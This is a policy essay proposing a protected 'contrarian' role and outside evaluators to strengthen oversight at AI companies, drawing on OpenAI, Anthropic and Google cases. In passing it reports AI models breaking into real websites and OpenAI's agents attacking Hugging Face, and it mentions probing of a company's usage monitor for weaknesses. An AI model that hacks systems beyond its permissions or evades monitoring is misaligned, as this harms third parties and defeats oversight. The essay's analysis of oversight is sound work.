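In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's promise went beyond its written policy, which requires an outside review of a risk report if the Trust requests one. The policy also requires a review if a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public report leaves out information that safety researchers would need.

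The policy does set useful conditions for the reviews it requires. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company must avoid organisations whose income depends entirely on pleasing it and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see the report almost in full, are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, and may publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they keep its secrets. But the company may receive their comments after it has made its decision. Anthropic says it is working towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

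During the period covered by the August risk report, a METR staff member had already looked for ways to evade the system that monitors how Anthropic's own employees use its models. According to Zvi's summary, this person found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic knew about. Finding them required access that outsiders don't have to a finished product.

Anthropic also needed a prompt from outside to find its own security failures. Its models broke into real websites in three incidents during testing. The earliest took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its internal reviewers could not have objected to incidents nobody had noticed, so a company that wants useful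 criticism also has to look for evidence of problems.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. The lawmakers asked whether it would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date. Their question is a good test of the September promise, because a company can let an evaluator in and still withhold the results.

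OpenAI repeated its promise in October, according to NPR, and named its four outside assessors in November. As of early December, Anthropic does not seem to have published terms for its own evaluators, including whether staff may approach them without a manager's approval.

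## What a protected contrarian role would require, and the arguments against it

Internal critics at AI companies depend on the executives they criticise for their jobs, their information and any reply to their objections. In a protected contrarian role, rules would secure some of what now depends on those executives' goodwill. No leading AI company seems to have created such a role, and most people who have argued for something similar have proposed only parts of it.

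### The case for the role

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 argued for protecting dissent mainly on safety grounds. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", and that the freedom to address those risks without fear "is itself an essential safety mechanism". A researcher who fears dismissal may speak late or not at all, so the company learns of the risk later than it could have.

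The "Right to Warn" signatories argued that AI companies might not fix this themselves because they have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives an example of what can follow, in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The paper suggests that an ethics board independent of management could take such a case to the directors.

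*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) comes closer to proposing a contrarian role. It recommends that any centralised project to build artificial general intelligence have a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, and suggests that the project's internal auditors may be well suited to use it.

A contrarian role would protect fewer people than these proposals would, but more strongly. A company is unlikely to promise thousands of employees that no manager can dismiss them, but it could promise that to two or three. But the person who discovers a fault will often be someone outside the role.

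### Mandate, selection and access

A contrarian would examine the company's most consequential decisions and say honestly whether they are sound. These would include starting a large training run, using a new model widely inside the company, releasing it, and blocking a critical research paper. The contrarian would be free to approve a decision, because in the experiments on appointed critics, instructing them to object removed the benefit of dissent. The contrarian would choose which decisions to examine, since a manager who controlled the agenda could keep awkward subjects off it.

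The role would not include a veto, because executives would have a strong reason to give one only to someone who would never use it.

The board's safety committee would choose the contrarian from senior employees with good records who had already expressed doubts, perhaps in a private survey. Executives need some say in the choice, because the contrarian will see secrets. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, describes a reasonable limit on that say in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Executives could screen a contrarian on the same grounds, but could not reject one for unwelcome opinions.

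A single three-year term would stop the contrarian from softening objections to win reappointment. The contrarian's bonuses should not depend on launches. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its outside assessors, and a company could similarly bar a contrarian from moving straight into a product job.

The contrarian would see whatever the executives making the decision see, including test results and internal messages. Outside assessors at OpenAI see much less. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack," where employees message one another. If executives refused the contrarian's request for information, they would have to record the refusal and show it to the board. Transluce negotiated a similar arrangement. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

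### Written answers and the board

A contrarian would object in a short document that identifies the decision, the expected harm, the evidence, and what would change the contrarian's mind. The responsible executive would have to reply in writing within ten working days, and before the decision took effect. The executive would have to say which factual claims the company accepts and why it still wants to go ahead, not just restate company policy.

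OpenAI has already promised part of what a protected contrarian role would require. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company said it would document relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The role would also require the company to answer the person who objected.

Some decisions, such as an urgent security fix, cannot wait. In those cases the executive could go ahead but would have to accept responsibility for the risk, as at NASA.

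A contrarian who found the answer inadequate would take the objection directly to the board. Schuett argued that directors need information from sources other than management, and that OpenAI's 2023 board crisis showed how much it can matter when executives know things the board doesn't. The board also needs the power to act on what it learns, a power OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee.

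Transluce's staff can take disagreements about their access or redactions to that committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. OpenAI's employees have a less direct formal route. When OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, it said that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handled reported violations, and that some issues might also go to the board's audit committee. The security team later questioned Korbak and his colleagues about a suspected leak, so an employee might hesitate to report through that team.

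### Outside bodies and what they may hear

The board would give the contrarian a written list of outside bodies and the kinds of information each may receive. OpenAI's policy names four government agencies to which employees may make reports: the National Labor Relations Board, the EEOC, the SEC and the California attorney general's office. None of them specialises in testing dangerous models. A contrarian's list should therefore add technical evaluators such as METR, especially as the law does not protect disclosures to them. The company could set limits like these:

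| Information | Board | Government agencies | Listed evaluators | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrarian's opinion of a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a published summary |
| Test results and failed safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a published summary, after redaction |
| Model designs and working attack methods | Yes | If needed to explain a danger | Only if cleared for them | No |
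| Colleagues' personal information | If relevant | If the law allows it | No | No |

Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, accepted a rule that makes candid conversations with employees less risky for the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps a careless remark from going straight into a public report, which weakens the case for also making employees get approval before they talk. It does not stop an evaluator from learning a secret and repeating it privately.

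The company should also say which channels to use and keep a record of what is sent through them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) gives "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. A contrarian can follow such a rule only if the company has named the approved channels. If the company and the contrarian later disagreed about what the contrarian had shared, they could check the record.

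### Removal, pay and publication

Only the board or an outside panel could remove a contrarian, and only for a cause stated in writing, such as dishonesty, disclosures outside the list or persistent failure to do the work. The contrarian would see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI staff were passing on allegations about a "shared board-level memo", and that nobody had raised these allegations with them before their dismissal. They therefore had no chance to correct what they believed was a mistake.

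A panel would be safer than the board if the directors were close to the chief executive. Fortune (2024) reports that after OpenAI's board fired and quickly rehired Sam Altman in November 2023, three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats. The company could choose one panel member and the contrarian another, and those two could choose the chair. If the company suspected theft, it could suspend the contrarian's access immediately but would have to keep paying the contrarian until the panel decided. Abolishing the post in a reorganisation would count as removal.

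A contrarian who was removed would receive full pay for the rest of the term or for a year, whichever was longer, unless the panel found serious misconduct. The company could not make this pay conditional on silence. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but a company shouldn't rely on finding people who can afford that risk. Guaranteed pay would also make it expensive to remove a critic for convenience.

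If the board sided with the executives and the contrarian still disagreed, the company would publish both positions within 30 days. It could remove secrets, but it could not remove material "simply because a finding is unfavorable", a limit taken from Apollo's terms. Over time, outsiders could compare both sides' predictions with what happened and judge which side had been right more often.

Objections about unreleased models are harder to make public. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company, but the board's committee will receive the complete findings. A company could likewise keep a contrarian's objection private, give it in full to a board committee, and announce publicly that a disagreement remains unresolved.

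### The disputed paper of 2020

Suppose Google had appointed Timnit Gebru to such a post before she began work on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". When Megan Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper, Google would have had to give Gebru its criticisms in writing and answer her six-page reply. One of Google's engineers might then have noticed the paper's mistaken estimate of emissions, which Gebru and her co-authors could have corrected. If Gebru and Google still disagreed about the rest, she could have asked the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to decide, and Google would have had to publish a summary of any dispute that remained.

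The removal rule would have made the biggest difference. Under it, Google could not have ended Gebru's employment the day after she sent her two emails. It could have told a panel that her message to the mailing list was misconduct, and she could have replied. The rules would also need to treat a conditional offer to leave as a resignation only once the employee confirms it in writing.

None of this would have settled whether the paper was good enough to publish under Google's name, or whether a manager may tell colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. Gebru would still have relied on discrimination law for her complaints about the treatment of women and Black employees, which would have fallen outside a contrarian's mandate. If Google had given the post to someone else, that person could have contested the retraction, but Google could still have dismissed Gebru at will.

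### The 2026 contacts with METR

If Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's contrarian, he would already have had a list of what he could tell METR about the Hugging Face attack when he first dealt with METR. The list would have had gaps, because OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. But he could have asked for a decision on each unclear item and kept a record of the answer.

OpenAI would later have had to say which communication broke which rule. Korbak says nobody told him this. A panel could have read the messages in private, so OpenAI could have proved its case without publishing secrets.

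The rules might also have helped OpenAI. Redwood Research had helped investigate the attack, but that would not have cleared Ryan Greenblatt, who worked there, to learn how the Astra model worked. If a contrarian had shared those details with him, OpenAI would have had a clear reason to dismiss that person. The researchers deny sharing them. A panel could not have recovered the researchers' disappearing messages, but a rule requiring recorded channels would have prohibited using such messages for company business.

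The panel would not have settled whether OpenAI also wanted to get rid of inconvenient critics. Jasmine Wang, who was dismissed over an executive's email, would have been protected only if she had also held a contrarian's post, and none of the three did. A company with two contrarians will always employ many more people who talk to evaluators, so it should give all of them the list of permitted contacts.

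### A break-even sum

Hearing an objection takes senior people's time and may hold up a launch. Let *c* be the average cost of hearing one objection, *q* the share of objections that are sound, and *a* the chance that hearing a sound one averts the harm. An objection is sound here if the harm would otherwise happen. The role pays for itself when the harm is greater than

*c* / (*q* × *a*)

With invented values of $10 million for *c*, 0.25 for *q* and 0.5 for *a*, the break-even harm is $80 million. Eight objections cost $80 million in total. On average, two of them are sound, and hearing those two averts one harm.

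The result depends heavily on these guesses. If only one objection in 20 is sound, the break-even harm rises to $400 million. If, in addition, hearing a sound objection averts the harm only one time in ten, it rises to $2 billion. Many real objections are about a risk of harm rather than a certain harm. With the original numbers, an objection that correctly identifies a 1% risk is worth hearing only if the harm would exceed $8 billion. The value of *a* should exclude cases where someone else would have prevented the harm anyway.

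Nobody has measured these quantities at an AI company, but the formula helps explain the role's design. Careful selection and full access should raise *q*, direct contact with the board should raise *a*, and short documents with deadlines should keep *c* low.

### Harm to outsiders and the case for a legal duty

A company deciding whether to create the role will weigh the cost only against its own potential losses. If criminals use its model to shut down hospitals, patients bear most of the harm, which economists call an externality because it falls on outsiders. The company may pay damages and lose customers, but victims cannot always trace an attack to a particular model, and a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it owns. The revenue from a launch, by contrast, arrives quickly and may raise the pay of the people who approved it.

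Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company expects to bear 10% of any harm. The role would then save the company more than it cost only if the total harm exceeded $800 million. For harms between $80 million and $800 million, the role would benefit society but lose the company money. For a harm of $1 billion, the property damage threshold in SB 53, hearing one objection would save society an average of $125 million. A company that bore only 5% of that harm would save an average of $6.25 million, less than the role's $10 million cost.

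Too few companies would therefore create the role voluntarily, which is the best argument for a legal duty. But delay can also harm outsiders, for example if a useful medical model reaches patients late, so a law should apply only where the possible harm is very large. SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds offer a starting point.

OpenAI has already made agreements with two state attorneys general that should reduce the problem. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the company's restructuring, the agreements require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. But directors can apply that rule only to dangers they hear about.

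Instead of requiring a contrarian role, legislators could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. That would encourage companies to listen without dictating how, but it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A law on contrarian roles could set deadlines, pay and removal rules, which a regulator can check, but it could not make executives listen. Since nobody has tested the role, such a law should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.

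### Tokenism, capture and isolation

A company could appoint a contrarian, mention the role in every safety report and carry on as before. This would be worse than having no contrarian if regulators and employees believed someone was handling the problem. Israel's devil's advocate unit kept its right to disagree while it lost staff and standing.

Deadlines and written answers would at least leave a record. The board could count the objections, late replies and changed decisions, and notice if executives were neglecting the post. An executive could still meet every deadline with an empty answer, so the best defence is to publish unresolved disputes and let outsiders judge the replies. Outsiders can learn much less from a written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its "speak-up culture" because the framework itself did not guarantee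 anonymity or freedom from retaliation. OpenAI had a separate hotline and a ban on retaliation, but a score based on published promises cannot show whether either works, and it could also reward a company for a well-written description of a token role.

A contrarian may also come to share the company's assumptions after a year among friends who believe in its plans. People can feel pressure without being threatened. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what research was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A contrarian who resists such influence may become isolated, as some objectors at the NRC said they had.

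The remedies for isolation and for being won over conflict, since a contrarian who sits with the product team hears more but is easier to win over. A fixed term limits how long a contrarian who has been won over can stay, and guaranteed access makes exclusion from meetings less damaging. Appointing two contrarians would give each an ally. These measures wouldn't make colleagues like the contrarians, so the job would probably still involve some isolation.

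### Leaks, poor work and silent colleagues

Joshua Achiam's objection to the "Right to Warn" letter also applies to a protected contrarian role. If a contrarian can report a failed test to METR, product teams may no longer discuss problems early enough to fix them easily.

But the contrarian's right would be much narrower than the one Achiam criticised. It would not cover giving secrets to newspapers, and the list would make a real leak easier to prove than a vague charge of mishandling "sensitive information". Teams might still become more guarded. The company would have to accept that, because the people who control a decision can easily ignore a critic who can speak only to them.

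Strong protection could also shelter someone who is bad at the job, and a baseless objection may take as much time and effort to hear as a good one. A panel could remove a contrarian who repeatedly ignored evidence, so that the company would not have to keep a poor one until the term ended. The panel should judge the contrarian's reasoning and not just the outcome, because a company can ignore a sound warning and still avoid harm by luck.

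Employers that copy the role from other companies should worry more about its effect on the rest of their staff, who may stop objecting once the company pays someone to do it.

A manager could tell a worried engineer to take a concern to the contrarian, who might know less about the fault than the engineer does. A company that created the post mainly because its rivals had one might not notice this happening. None of the experiments on appointed critics tested for it. *How to design an AI ethics board* warns that making an ethics board the contact point for whistleblowers "could easily make things worse". The arrangement would work only if employees trusted the board and knew of its commitment to protect them, and if at least one member had relevant experience.

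A contrarian would have to meet the same conditions. They could present colleagues' objections anonymously, and could advise those colleagues on how to protect themselves, as Schuett suggested internal auditors might. The company should count the objections that other employees raise before and after it creates the post. If the number fell sharply and the contrarian was not passing on the missing objections, the company should redesign the role or end it.

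### Races between companies

A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and if the rival releases something equally dangerous, the harm happens anyway. If there is an 80% chance that a rival would cause the same harm, *a* in the break-even calculation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the break-even harm rises from $80 million to $400 million. Anthropic used a similar argument when it narrowed its promise to pause.

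This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against spending ten days on an answer. Many objections also call for a repair rather than a delay. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring had identified a weakness in their own company's tests, and a rival's launch would not have caused OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

A legal duty on every large developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, though it would not bind companies in other countries. Voluntary promises offer less reassurance. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president signed in September 2026. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a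 company that fears losing a race may want a stronger guarantee than a rival's moral obligation.

### Outside review alone

Some former insiders doubt that a company can police itself at all. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who cite their experience inside a frontier lab and helping whistleblowers, argue that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Gebru reached a similar conclusion after leaving Google.

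One argument against the role is that even a well-protected contrarian is too close to the company, and the money would be better spent on outsiders. The outsiders' record gives this argument some support. METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports, and NPR reports that another outside assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, raised concern across the field.

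But outsiders depend on the company too, mainly for access. A letter published in September by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited an independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but its first pilot lasts only six weeks and OpenAI can request redactions to its report. Mowshowitz thought the work of a third assessor, Goodfire, looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

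Outside reviewers have also tended to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. Apollo proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees. Its own agreement with OpenAI provides less access than that, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its six evaluators can publicly explain the limits on their work during their four months at OpenAI.

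Even an evaluator with full access needs to know where to look. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". A contrarian could tell METR which records to request, and METR could publish its conclusion, which executives would find harder to dismiss than one colleague's opinion.

If legislators could require only outside review or a protected contrarian role, they should choose outside review, with a legal right to see records and interview staff in confidence. Outside review would not depend on the courage of one or two employees, and several organisations could check each other's work. Evaluators do not have that legal right today. Until they do, they will often need someone inside the company to notice a problem before executives decide what to disclose.
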